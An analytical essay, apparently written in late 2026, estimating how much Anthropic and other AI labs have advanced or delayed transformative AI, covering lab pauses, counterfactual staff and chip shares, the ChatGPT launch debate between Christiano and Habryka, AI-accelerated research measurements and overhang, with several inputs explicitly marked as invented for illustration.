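At Epoch's usual rate of 14 points a year, a complete two-week stop means about half a point less progress. The 19-day Fable suspension corresponds to 0.7 points, and Anthropic's six-week delay of its next training run corresponds to 1.6. But the 90 percent range around a single model's score is about 3 points in each direction. If the errors in two scores are independent, the range for the difference between them is about 4.2 points in each direction, or 3.6 months of progress. A single lab would have to stop for longer than that before researchers could expect to see the effect by comparing one model from before the stop with one from after.

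The choice of test can also matter more than the pause. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its large run, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the model came from the company's largest training run so far. In the first results from Artificial Analysis, quoted by Willison (2026), Astra scored 61 on the general index, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That was 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and also behind a new model from Meta. On the coding index, Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 2 points. The general index could be taken as evidence that the two-week summer pause set OpenAI back, and the coding index as evidence that progress continued, though the pause probably explains very little of either result.

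Daily figures would be more useful. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, could show which models Fable's users switched to on 12 June and how many switched back in July. If most went to an older Claude, rivals gained little revenue from the suspension, but if most went to OpenAI and stayed, even a short withdrawal helped pay for a competitor's research. Chip rental prices and job advertisements also change quickly enough to reflect an interruption this short. These figures would show whether rivals had gained the resources to go faster, although they wouldn't measure progress towards transformative AI.

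### If Anthropic stopped alone

People who oppose a pause by Anthropic alone expect its rivals to fill the gap. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, makes a similar argument about countries. In posts that Kahn quotes, he says that American rules would handicap the country against China, "which will not adopt the same constraints". Kahn replies that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. That is true but doesn't answer Sacks, because labelling rules don't slow training. OpenAI's leaders seem to share the worry that others would carry on. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in a briefing during the summer pause, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke of urgency and of the need to prepare for similar development elsewhere.

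Supporters of one developer pausing alone expect the alarm it raises to slow others down, as a well-publicised closure might. Sceptics answer that a pause without published evidence would look like a bad business decision or a publicity stunt.

The events of July favor the supporters on one point. News from OpenAI led Anthropic to stop its cyber evaluations within two days, the clearest case so far of one lab's trouble slowing another. But Anthropic was reacting to a description of the incident, not to OpenAI's training pause, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Anthropic knew from the description what to look for, and it found the same kind of problem in its own records. In September the news was mostly about the pause itself, and no other lab is known to have followed. Two cases aren't much of a pattern, but they fit the view that other labs respond to evidence of a danger they can check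 for themselves. Amodei says much the same about his own company in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that much stronger action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

A rough calculation with invented inputs shows how much these reactions might matter. Suppose Anthropic leads by three weeks and stops for six, while its rivals keep their usual pace. New capabilities then arrive at most three weeks late, because a rival would reach them by then. If revenue from Anthropic's customers lets the rivals work 5 percent faster during the six weeks, the delay shrinks by about two days. If instead there is a 10 percent chance that all the rivals stop for the same six weeks, the expected delay grows by about two days. This suggests that either reaction changes the effect of a short pause only slightly, unless the pause leads to something much longer-lasting, such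 as a new law or a permanent loss of customers.

### The joint slowdown that Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed three steps rather than a unilateral stop: outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The first is the only step Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

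If every leading lab slows down together, no rival can use the time to catch up. In the example, a joint stop of six weeks delays new capabilities by six weeks instead of three, before accounting for any overhang (unused potential that makes progress faster afterwards). Each lab also risks less than it would by stopping alone, provided it can check on the others. Anthropic likewise distinguishes decisions within one company from pacing across the field, which it says must be verifiable. It repeated its support for a coordinated approach in its later assessment of the three break-ins.

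The pauses of 2026 therefore did not test Amodei's proposal. In September, OpenAI's rivals had not promised to stop, so the fact that they continued shows little about whether they would keep such a promise. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times, but neither company has said it would hold back its training indefinitely while the other continued.

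A joint slowdown would also be harder to measure than a lone pause. If every leading American lab took part, the only developers left for comparison would be those outside the agreement, mostly in China, and they might speed up because of it. A difference-in-differences estimate would then overstate the agreement's effect by including their extra speed in the slowdown. Researchers could instead compare progress with earlier forecasts, if any were recorded before the agreement.

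## Turning the separate effects into one change of date

Adding up the estimates for staff, chips, money and ideas would give too large a total, because some of them measure the same work. Some also give the date of a product, while others give the date of a capability. Combining them requires removing the overlaps and expressing the rest as a change in the date of one capability.

### Counting each effect once

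Suppose Anthropic releases a strong coding model, and OpenAI responds by renting an extra $5 billion of chips, which brings its next model forward by two weeks. Someone studying release dates would measure the two weeks directly, while someone studying investment would find the $5 billion and convert it into about two weeks. Both would be right, but adding their results would count the same two weeks twice and give a total of about four weeks.

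The simplest safeguard is to sort the effects by who did the extra research and what they used, regardless of what prompted it.

| Entry | What belongs in it | What would count it twice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own research | Staff and chips that rivals would not have used | The money that paid for them |
| Rivals' extra resources | Staff and chips that rivals added because of the developer | The earlier releases that those resources made possible |
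| Rivals' better use of what they had | Longer hours, and ideas that reached them sooner | A response measured from release dates |

OpenAI's $5 billion belongs in the middle row whether a product launch or a share sale prompted it. An event study measures all kinds of reactions by rivals together, so it can be used to check the entries for rivals, but not as another entry. The table excludes releases that came out earlier only because they were tested less, since they didn't speed up research.

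The entries add up to the fraction of a period's progress that would not have happened without the developer. For 2025 and 2026, the pooled-input formula puts Anthropic's own research at about 5 percent, if rivals would have absorbed half of its 19 percent share and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Adding an invented 3 percent for rivals' extra resources and 2 percent for their better use of existing ones brings the total to 10 percent.

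### A worked estimate for 2021 to 2026

The next step is to multiply each period's fraction, $f_i$, by its length, $d_i$, and add the results:

$$L = \sum_i f_i d_i$$

$L$ is how many months of progress the world without the developer would lack at the end. The table calculates $L$ over three two-year periods. All the percentages are invented.

| Case | 2021–22 | 2023–24 | 2025–26 | Lost progress | Resulting delay |
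|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 0.8 months | 0.8 months |
| Central | 1% | 5% | 10% | 3.8 months | 4.3 months |
| High | 5% | 15% | 25% | 10.8 months | 14.4 months |

In the central case, the three periods contribute 0.24, 1.2 and 2.4 months of lost progress, for a total of 3.84 months. The delay is longer than this because the world without Anthropic also moves more slowly while it catches up. At 90 percent of the actual speed, it needs $3.84/0.9 = 4.3$ months to make up the lost progress. In the high case it moves at only 75 percent, so 10.8 months of lost progress take 14.4 months to make up.

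The 2025–26 figures reflect different assumptions about what rivals would have done without Anthropic. If they had absorbed 90 percent of its staff and chips, the formula gives a loss of only 1 percent from its own research, and the low case adds another 1 percent for its effects on others. The high case assumes that rivals would have absorbed almost none of these resources and that almost none of Anthropic's work duplicated theirs. This gives a loss of 19 percent from its own research, plus 6 percent from its effects on others.

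Changing one period at a time, with the other two at their central values, shows which input matters most.

| Input changed | Range of the input | Lost progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | 0.2% to 5% | 3.6 to 4.8 months |
| 2023–24 | 1% to 15% | 2.9 to 6.2 months |
| 2025–26 | 2% to 25% | 1.9 to 7.4 months |

The width of the range comes mostly from the last period, even though most arguments about Anthropic's effect concern its founding and the launch of ChatGPT. The best way to improve the estimate is therefore to study how rivals would have used Anthropic's chips in 2025 and 2026, and how much more those rivals spent because of Anthropic.

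The sum also treats a month of progress in 2021 as equal to a month of progress in 2026. If AI progressed twice as fast in the last period as in the first two, the 1.44 months lost earlier would take 0.72 months to make up at the later speed. Total lost progress would fall to 3.1 months, and the delay would fall to about 3.5 months.

### From an earlier product to an earlier capability

ChatGPT's launch is the hardest item to include in this sum. It brought a product forward by up to 3.4 months, but people disagree about how much of that carried over to later AI systems. Holden Karnofsky replied in 2023 to a critic who thought Anthropic had shortened timelines by 3 to 5 months. He called it a big leap to conclude that transformative AI would arrive some months early because a product came out that many months early. Karnofsky writes about AI risk, is married to Anthropic's president and later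 joined the company.

Karnofsky's main objection was that research would have continued while OpenAI held ChatGPT back. He expected most of the progress in those months to come from companies that were already active, which had enough money to work at close to full speed. GPT-4 would have come out on the same date and been just as good.

He also considered two models of what makes investors act. In one, ChatGPT set off excitement about AI, and money and talent then moved into the field as fast as they could, so an earlier launch brought investment earlier. In the other, investment depends on how impressive the best visible AI is. In that case, GPT-4 would have attracted the same money in March 2023 with or without ChatGPT, and image generators such as Midjourney were drawing in investors anyway. Karnofsky guessed that the truth was somewhere between the two.

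The critic replied that 3 to 5 months was more likely a minimum. An earlier launch brings forward investment, demand for chips and recruitment, and AI then helps with the research, so the early gains compound.

A small model can test this reply. Suppose a launch starts a boom $N$ months early, and the boom then runs exactly as it would have run later. Let $k$ be the speed of progress when the later capability arrives, as a multiple of the speed before the boom. Without the early launch, researchers would still have made $N$ months of progress at the old speed while they waited. That progress is worth $N/k$ months at the final speed, so the acceleration is

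$$a = wN\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

where $w$ is the share of the boom that depends on the launch date rather than on visible capability. Karnofsky's point about continuing research is the $1/k$ term, and his point about investors is a low $w$. The table uses an $N$ of 3.4 months and multiplies the result by the invented 30 percent chance that worry about Anthropic caused the early launch. The values of $w$ and $k$ are also invented.

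| $w$ | $k$ | Acceleration from the early launch | Expected part due to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.1 months | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.9 months | 8 days |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 months | 14 days |
| 1 | 10 | 3.1 months | 28 days |

Compounding increases the acceleration by raising $k$, but however large $k$ gets, the acceleration never exceeds $N$. $N$ is therefore a maximum, not the minimum the critic claimed. Karnofsky similarly argued that launches that excite investors were almost certain to happen at some point before transformative AI, so having them all three months earlier should bring transformative AI forward by three months at most.

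The effect can exceed this limit only if the early launch added something that would otherwise never have existed. Examples would be a lab founded because of ChatGPT that nobody would have founded after GPT-4, or a longer series of competitive responses. The critic argued that each new feature from one company puts pressure on the others to find another, which would add steps to the race as well as make steps happen earlier.

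The evidence on $w$ is mixed. OpenAI's earlier chatbot demonstration drew almost no reaction, so a visible capability was not enough to start a boom. In May 2026, however, investors put $65 billion into Anthropic when only selected partners could use its best model. By then they seemed to need evidence of capability and revenue more than a popular launch. So $w$ was probably much higher in 2022 than it is now. Karnofsky's view moved in the same direction. In mid-2022 he worried about this kind of acceleration, but after ChatGPT came out he thought one more company would add much less to it.

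With the middle values, Anthropic's part in ChatGPT's launch adds 8 days, about a fifth of the 1.2 months in the central case for 2023–24. Other effects would have to account for the rest.

### Overhang, regulation and safety norms

Some of the lost progress would come back without anyone trying to recover it. When a field falls behind, easier ideas remain to be found, and chip factories and power stations keep growing in the meantime. This overhang of unused ideas and capacity makes later progress faster.

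*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) includes an extreme version in its appendix. Let $A$ stand for the quality of algorithms, $T$ for the computing power used in training and $C$ for the resulting capability:

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. With a $T$ of 10 and an $A$ of 12, capability is 100. Removing a lab that contributed a tenth of the algorithms lowers $A$ to 10.8 but leaves capability at 100, because there wasn't yet enough computing power to use the lost ideas. Removing a lab that contributed a quarter lowers $A$ to 9 and capability to 90. The paper cites work by Gundlach and colleagues showing that past algorithmic progress favoured large-scale training, though it doesn't claim that the real relationship is this extreme.

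Overhang makes the high case hard to defend. If research inputs triple every year, losing 19 percent of them can delay the field by only about 2.3 months, even with no reabsorption. The high case attributes a larger speedup than that to Anthropic's research in 2025–26 alone. It could still be right if Anthropic had ideas that other developers would not have produced with any amount of extra spending, or if inputs were about to stop growing.

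Overhang can also cause double counting. The reabsorbed share already includes the chips that rivals would have rented in Anthropic's absence, so those chips can't also sit idle until a later burst of progress.

Governments' attention is another offset. Karnofsky noted that a later ChatGPT would have meant later interest from policymakers, and he thought regulation depended even more than research on how long ago the excitement began. Bringing a law forward has little effect, though. If a law that slows progress by 10 percent takes effect three months sooner, it delays the field by about nine days. A law that would otherwise never have passed matters more. A 10 percent chance of one that slows progress by 10 percent for two years reduces the expected acceleration by 0.24 months.

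Resistance to AI already slows some construction. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Very little of this opposition concerns Anthropic in particular. Cunningham and colleagues also mention the Trump administration's reaction to Mythos, which was tougher than its earlier hands-off approach would have suggested. But when Amodei called for regulation in September, President Trump called fears about AI "a hoax" and rejected new rules, Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. So Anthropic's models and its warnings have had different effects on the same government.

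Safety norms slow rivals if they take resources from capabilities research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety work. Suppose Anthropic's example leads the whole field to move 2 percent of its research computing from capabilities to safety. With a $\lambda$ of 0.5, progress slows by 1 percent, or 0.24 months over two years. Some safety work also improves products, which would make the slowdown smaller.

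Companies have an excuse to drop norms that burden them more than this. In *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, Davidson (2025) proposes that each lab commit to a speed limit on its own progress. He allows an exception if the lab would otherwise fall behind a demonstrably less cautious competitor. The exception is reasonable, but in a close race several labs may each believe it applies to them.

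With invented offsets, the central delay of 4.3 months falls to 3.2 if overhang makes up a quarter of it, then to 2.7 after subtracting 0.24 months each for regulation and norms. The same offsets reduce the low case from 0.8 months to about 0.1, so people who think Anthropic's effect is small have more reason to take the offsets seriously. A norm that makes rivals test more carefully without slowing their research should be counted in $B$, the risk removed, rather than subtracted from the months.

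### How much faster AI makes Anthropic

AI now helps with AI research, so a lab with better models can contribute a larger share of progress than its share of staff and chips. The period 2025–26 already has the most influence on the sum.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. On a test of speeding up training code, Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it run four times as fast.

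In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a newer measure, which tracks who directs the work. It uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" if it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. According to Mint, Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

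None of these figures measures the speedup of AI progress. Anthropic says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that code review has become a bottleneck. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that don't get faster limit the speedup of the whole. If writing code took a hypothetical 40 percent of the time in a research project and became eight times as fast, the project would go only $1/(0.6 + 0.4/8) \approx 1.5$ times as fast.

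The index has its own weaknesses. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Tom's Hardware points out that the June report doesn't separate the gains due to AI-assisted research from those due to more chips, more data and human researchers.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, criticizes Anthropic in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* for not explaining what "productivity" meant in its fourfold figure, although the possible meanings have very different consequences. Employees who do everything four times as fast are worth much more than a staff four times as large, because many people working in parallel get in each other's way. Doing last week's tasks four times as fast is different from both, since those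 tasks include low-value ones that people would have skipped without AI.

Redwood Research interprets the figure as everyone working four times as fast, and converts it into a speed of AI progress in two steps. Research also needs experiments, which need chips, so faster staff raise the speed of algorithmic research only to about $4^{0.55} = 2.1$ times. About a third of AI progress comes from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect, so overall progress speeds up to

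$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 2.1 + \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 1.75$$

times the old rate. The organization doubted that the real gain was so large and guessed that staff worked about 1.55 times as fast, which the same formula turns into about 1.2 times the old rate of progress. The exponent is uncertain too. With the other values that Redwood Research considers plausible, 0.3 and 0.7, a true fourfold gain would speed up progress by anything from 1.3 to 2.1 times.

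METR (2026) had similar doubts about a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It criticized the survey's sample size and question framing, and added that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

More recent evidence points to a larger effect. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to its internal evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. He adds that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased internal models. Estimates based on public models, including most earlier estimates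 for Anthropic, would miss part of it.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without more people or chips. The answer depends on elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. In the paper's model, acceleration sustains itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \cdot \varepsilon_{R,C} \cdot \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

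The first term is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly triple each year, so the ratio is about 1. The last term is how strongly capability responds to better algorithms, which the paper puts at about 6.5 on a scale based on Epoch's index. The middle term, the response of research effort to more capable AI, must then exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive.

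The paper estimates the actual gain at 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and $1.09^{16}$ is about 4, the productivity gain that staff reported. Both the fourfold gain and the 9 percent derived from it are probably too high. Using Redwood Research's figure of 1.55 instead of 4 gives a gain of less than 3 percent per point. On this evidence, the loop was well short of sustaining itself, though according to the paper, it has probably strengthened. METR's later estimate of doubled speed doesn't establish whether the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and chips were also growing.

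A strong loop could also stall. Some algorithms have little room to improve. In the paper's example, software that uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can improve only twofold. AI does best on tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as Anthropic's test of training speed. If the other parts of model development don't improve as fast, they will limit overall progress after a "growth spurt".

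Multiplying Anthropic's acceleration by the strength of this loop would be a mistake. Suppose the world without Anthropic is four months behind at the end of 2026 and identical to ours from then on. If progress depends only on how good the existing models are, that world will repeat our history four months late. The capability gap may become enormous once progress is very fast, but the time gap stays at four months. If chip supply grows on the same schedule in both worlds, the time gap shrinks, because the delayed world has more chips at each stage. The time gap grows only if Anthropic's continuing work adds to it.

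### Leading, leaking and provoking

A speedup in Anthropic's own research accelerates the field only if Anthropic leads, if its methods leak to others or if it provokes rivals into working harder. Doubling the speed of Anthropic's research therefore doesn't by itself double the speed of the field.

The effect of leading depends on how much rivals also speed up. Suppose Anthropic and its best rival start level and share nothing. If Anthropic works at twice the old speed and the rival doesn't speed up, Anthropic leads by 12 months after a year. If the rival works at 1.8 times the old speed, the lead is only 1.3 months. Rivals also seem to be automating their research. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

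The public evidence shows no developer far ahead of the others. Stanford's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of one another on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI implies that voters would prefer Anthropic's answer about 53 percent of the time. But people judging short answers may not notice differences that matter for research, and the leaderboard leaves out unreleased models.

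This affects Anthropic's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint one. The argument is true as long as rivals get about the same benefit from their own AI. If Anthropic gained a long lead through automated research, its pause would matter more.

Anthropic had METR remove most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep out "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently believes it has methods its rivals lack. The redactions also make those methods less likely to leak, though staff who change jobs take some of what they know with them.

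A developer can provoke its rivals into moving faster without leaking anything to them. Davidson argues that dependence on chips has so far restrained the race, because labs have to wait for new chips and the money to buy them, and because each lab can roughly estimate from another's chip count how fast it could be moving. Rapid progress in software weakens both restraints. If a rival reads that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's research, up from almost nothing six months earlier, it can't tell from Anthropic's chip purchases how far ahead Anthropic is. Publishing the figure may help governments decide when to intervene, but it also gives competitors a reason to automate faster.

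## Judging the estimates already made

Few people have published a figure for how much one developer changed the arrival date of advanced AI. Nearly all the figures are informal guesses from forum discussions, and most concern OpenAI or several labs at once. The table lists them, along with two judgements without numbers.

| Action | Counterfactual | Outcome | Figure | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
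| Christiano works at OpenAI, 2017–20 | He does something else | Powerful AI | A few days earlier | "Wild" guess | 2023 or later |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | No release | AGI | 1–4 weeks earlier (Christiano) | Judgement, starting from investment | 2023 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | No ChatGPT | AGI | 8–16 weeks earlier (Habryka) | Weighted investment, plus a chance of a much worse race | 2023 |
| Anthropic operates for nine months | No Anthropic | Transformative AI | 3–5 months earlier | Judgement, mostly from release dates | 2023 |
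| Anthropic works on automating AI research | It doesn't | AGI | "At least a little" earlier | Judgement | 2025 |
| Everyone who shares Karnofsky's worries leaves AI companies | They stay | AI progress | Slightly slower | Judgement | July 2025 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stop | They carry on | AGI | 5–10 years later | Judgement | 2025 or later |
| A company moves half its chips and researchers to safety for two years | It makes a token effort | The company's own progress | About a year slower | Rule of thumb | 2025 |

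Nobody seems to have published a newer figure for Anthropic alone. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a 2026 analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, compares the model with the earlier trend rather than with a world without Anthropic, so the speedup in its title is not an estimate of Anthropic's effect.

### Ten billion dollars for ChatGPT

The most detailed argument, in the 2023 comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, concerns OpenAI's work rather than Anthropic's.

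Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued that ChatGPT had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He estimated that this was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which he considered almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano thought it mattered more that ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use, and that OpenAI could have had much the same effect by training the model on good examples of dialogue. He argued that ChatGPT went viral because people hadn't noticed how good language models had become, and that they would probably have noticed by GPT-4's release anyway.

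Habryka believed that Microsoft had trained its Bing chatbot without RLHF, and took the chatbot's erratic behaviour as a sign that RLHF made the difference between a viable and an unviable product. Others replied that Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

Christiano also objected that claims like Habryka's would add up to far more than there was to explain. He listed OpenAI's existence, decisions by Google's leaders, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the GPT-3 release and several other causes. Together, he wrote, these causes had to account for 100 percent of the variance in AI investment, not 100,000 percent.

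In response, Habryka guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, that it varied by about half from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on which products took off. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8 to 20 percent of that amount, which he thought reasonable for by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

Christiano then conceded part of the point, because the variances of independent causes add up to the total variance even when the effects themselves add up to much more than the overall variation. Suppose that investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. Its variance is $100^2 = 10{,}000$, and an independent cause that moves investment up or down by $10 billion contributes $10^2 = 100$. It would take 100 such causes to account for all the variance, and their effects would add up to $1 trillion. Another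 commenter added that counterfactual effects needn't sum to the total either. So Habryka could be right about the $10 billion. He would be wrong only if he added it to similar figures for GPT-3 and Google's leadership and treated the sum as the amount the field had gained.

### From dollars to weeks

After Habryka named a total, Christiano agreed that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2 to 5 percent. He guessed that this would bring AGI forward by 1 to 2 weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that AGI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released.

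Habryka thought this money would do more harm than the average dollar spent on AI, because more of it would go directly into AGI research, so he weighted it by a factor of 3 to 5. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race much worse. His final estimate was 8 to 16 weeks.

Neither Christiano nor Habryka stated how fast they expected investment to grow. To show how much the growth rate matters, the table applies the earlier money-to-time formula to Christiano's range of 2 to 5 percent and to the 6 to 25 percent it becomes after Habryka's weighting. The table assumes that the rise in spending is permanent.

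| Growth of spending per year | 2–5% more | 6–25% more |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.9–9.7 weeks | 12–44 weeks |
| 77% | 1.8–4.5 weeks | 5–20 weeks |
| Threefold | 0.9–2.3 weeks | 3–11 weeks |
| Fivefold | 0.6–1.6 weeks | 2–7 weeks |

The weighting accounts for most of the disagreement between Christiano's estimate of 1 to 2 weeks and Habryka's of 8 to 16 weeks, because it multiplies the result by 3 to 4.6 at any growth rate. Christiano's estimate fits spending that triples every year, and Habryka's fits best with growth of 77 percent a year, but different growth rates alone could hardly produce the gap. With a 3.5 percent rise and no weighting, Christiano would have to expect spending to grow about 2.5-fold a year to get 2 weeks, and Habryka would have to expect growth of only 17 percent a year to get 11 weeks.

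Some weighting is reasonable, since a dollar spent on training large language models surely does more for AGI than a dollar spent on recommending videos. But weighting the money by 3 to 5 amounts to comparing it with a total only a third to a fifth as large. Spending on that narrower research was probably growing faster than AI spending as a whole, so anyone who weights the money should also use a lower row of the table, where growth is faster. With a 3.5 percent rise, a weight of 4 and fivefold growth, the acceleration is about 4 weeks, the top of Christiano's range.

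The total is uncertain too. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high, because $50 billion at each of four big technology companies would pay for about 55,000 people per company, and these companies have only 100,000 to 200,000 employees each. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies combined. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organizations gives $150 billion, of which ChatGPT's $10 billion is nearly 7 percent. At threefold growth and without any weighting, that comes to 3 weeks.

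GPT-4, whose release neither man could use as a check at the time, came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT. An earlier start to the same boom could have saved at most those 15 weeks, so the top of Habryka's range requires a more lasting effect. He did expect one, since he worried that ChatGPT had brought more companies into the race and that Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing leaders.

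Anthropic's contribution is whatever effect it had on the timing of ChatGPT's launch. If we assume the invented 30 percent chance from earlier that worry about Anthropic caused the early launch, Anthropic's expected share is 2 to 8 days on Christiano's figures and 17 to 34 days on Habryka's.

Christiano guessed that his own work sped up AI progress by a few days, while Habryka's view implies at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF as a whole. The two estimates cover different things, because Christiano was one of several people working on RLHF and thought others would have done it once it mattered commercially. He also thought that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did little harm, because people in 2018 were doing so little each week to reduce the risk.

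### Three to five months for Anthropic

In 2023, a critic suggested to Karnofsky that Anthropic's existence had shortened timelines by 3 to 5 months over the previous nine months. This guess is the only published number for Anthropic itself.

A quick test is to divide the estimate by nine months. If Anthropic accounted for 3 to 5 of those months, then 33 to 56 percent of the whole field's progress depended on it, and AI advanced 1.5 to 2.25 times as fast as it would have without Anthropic.

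Anthropic's own research can't account for the whole 3 to 5 months. Even at the end of 2024, Anthropic had only 14 percent of the five leading labs' computing power. In the pooled-input formula, removing 14 percent of the input slows progress by at most 1.3 months over nine months, even if rivals take over none of that input and none of Anthropic's work duplicates theirs. Rivals' reactions would have to account for the remaining 1.7 to 3.7 months.

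The critic did have such reactions in mind, and argued that OpenAI had no other competitor at its level because Google had not been a serious player for seven months. In this account, OpenAI could have stayed longer with ChatGPT and then with a simpler GPT-4 if Anthropic had not existed. It also had to respond to a version of Claude that could take in about 100,000 tokens at once, far more than competing models could. But the critic said the guess rested mostly on the release dates of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the models behind both already existed when ChatGPT launched.

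A more charitable reading is that the events of those nine months attracted money that will bring transformative AI forward later. In that case, the investment formula applies instead of the test above. At 77 percent growth, a shift of 3 to 5 months requires spending to be permanently 15 to 27 percent higher. With Habryka's total, that would be $30 billion to $135 billion a year, or 3 to 13 times what he attributed to ChatGPT. It is hard to believe that Anthropic, which few people outside the industry had heard of in early 2023, had several times ChatGPT's effect on investors.

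The guess is therefore almost certainly too high as an estimate of how much sooner transformative AI will arrive, though a smaller version could be right. One month in nine would be 11 percent of progress, about twice the central-case figure for 2023–24.

Other participants in these debates have made strong claims without numbers. Another critic maintains that scaling up GPT and founding a competing lab each shortened timelines so much that nothing Anthropic did later could make up for it. A defender replied that if companies had scaled up language models later, they would have had better chips, so progress would have been faster once it began. The critic answered that the race itself had increased investment in chips, and admitted not knowing how to model this. One of Anthropic's first investors argued that in most alternative worlds, venture capitalists would have funded the company from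 the start. That would make the investor's own money easy to replace, but it doesn't show how replaceable Anthropic is.

### Slight slowdowns and lost decades

Karnofsky already thought in 2023 that further acceleration mattered less once ChatGPT was out. In July 2025, by then working at Anthropic, he addressed the much broader question of what would happen if everyone in the world who found AI as dangerous as he did stayed away from AI companies. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said he expected "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down." He thought other people who wanted to win would take the investment and much of the talent, and that progress would slow mainly because fewer capable people would be working on it.

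Karnofsky thought the same exodus ten years earlier would have had a larger, though still moderate, effect. People worried about safety were often the first to notice what AI could do, but others were not far behind. He also considered time less valuable then, because people would have done little with it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that around 2019 to 2021 the leaders of all the top labs were worried about AGI, so one lab slowing down might have led the others to do the same. Karnofsky called this "directionally true".

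Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, so a low estimate suits him, though he grants that a slowdown would be good in itself. His view of how easily investors and rivals would fill the gap agrees with the evidence on chips, but less well with the evidence on ideas, where a few people can be hard to replace.

The LessWrong writer who thinks Anthropic now shortens timelines "at least a little" is more critical but reaches a similar conclusion. In this account, Anthropic shortens timelines mainly by being one of two or three real competitors to OpenAI, which may therefore release products with less testing. Competition would have this effect even if OpenAI cared nothing about catastrophic risk, since any company otherwise has ordinary reasons to delay a product with bugs or security holes. So even this small effect may mostly be on when products are released.

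At the other extreme, another commenter finds it plausible that AGI would come 5 to 10 years later if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all stopped, because they see the remaining developers as followers or as pursuing dead ends. The commenter's evidence is that many researchers had been experimenting with training similar to o1's, but put large resources into it only after OpenAI had shown that it worked.

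We can't get Anthropic's effect by dividing this delay by three, which would give 20 to 40 months, because the delay comes from losing all three pioneers at once. If two of them carry on, the followers can still follow those two. An invented example with the kind of success rates used in patent-race models shows how uneven the losses can be. Suppose each of the three labs reaches AGI at a rate of 0.04 per year, and everyone else together at a rate of 0.08. The total rate is 0.2, so the expected wait is $1/0.2 = 5$ years.

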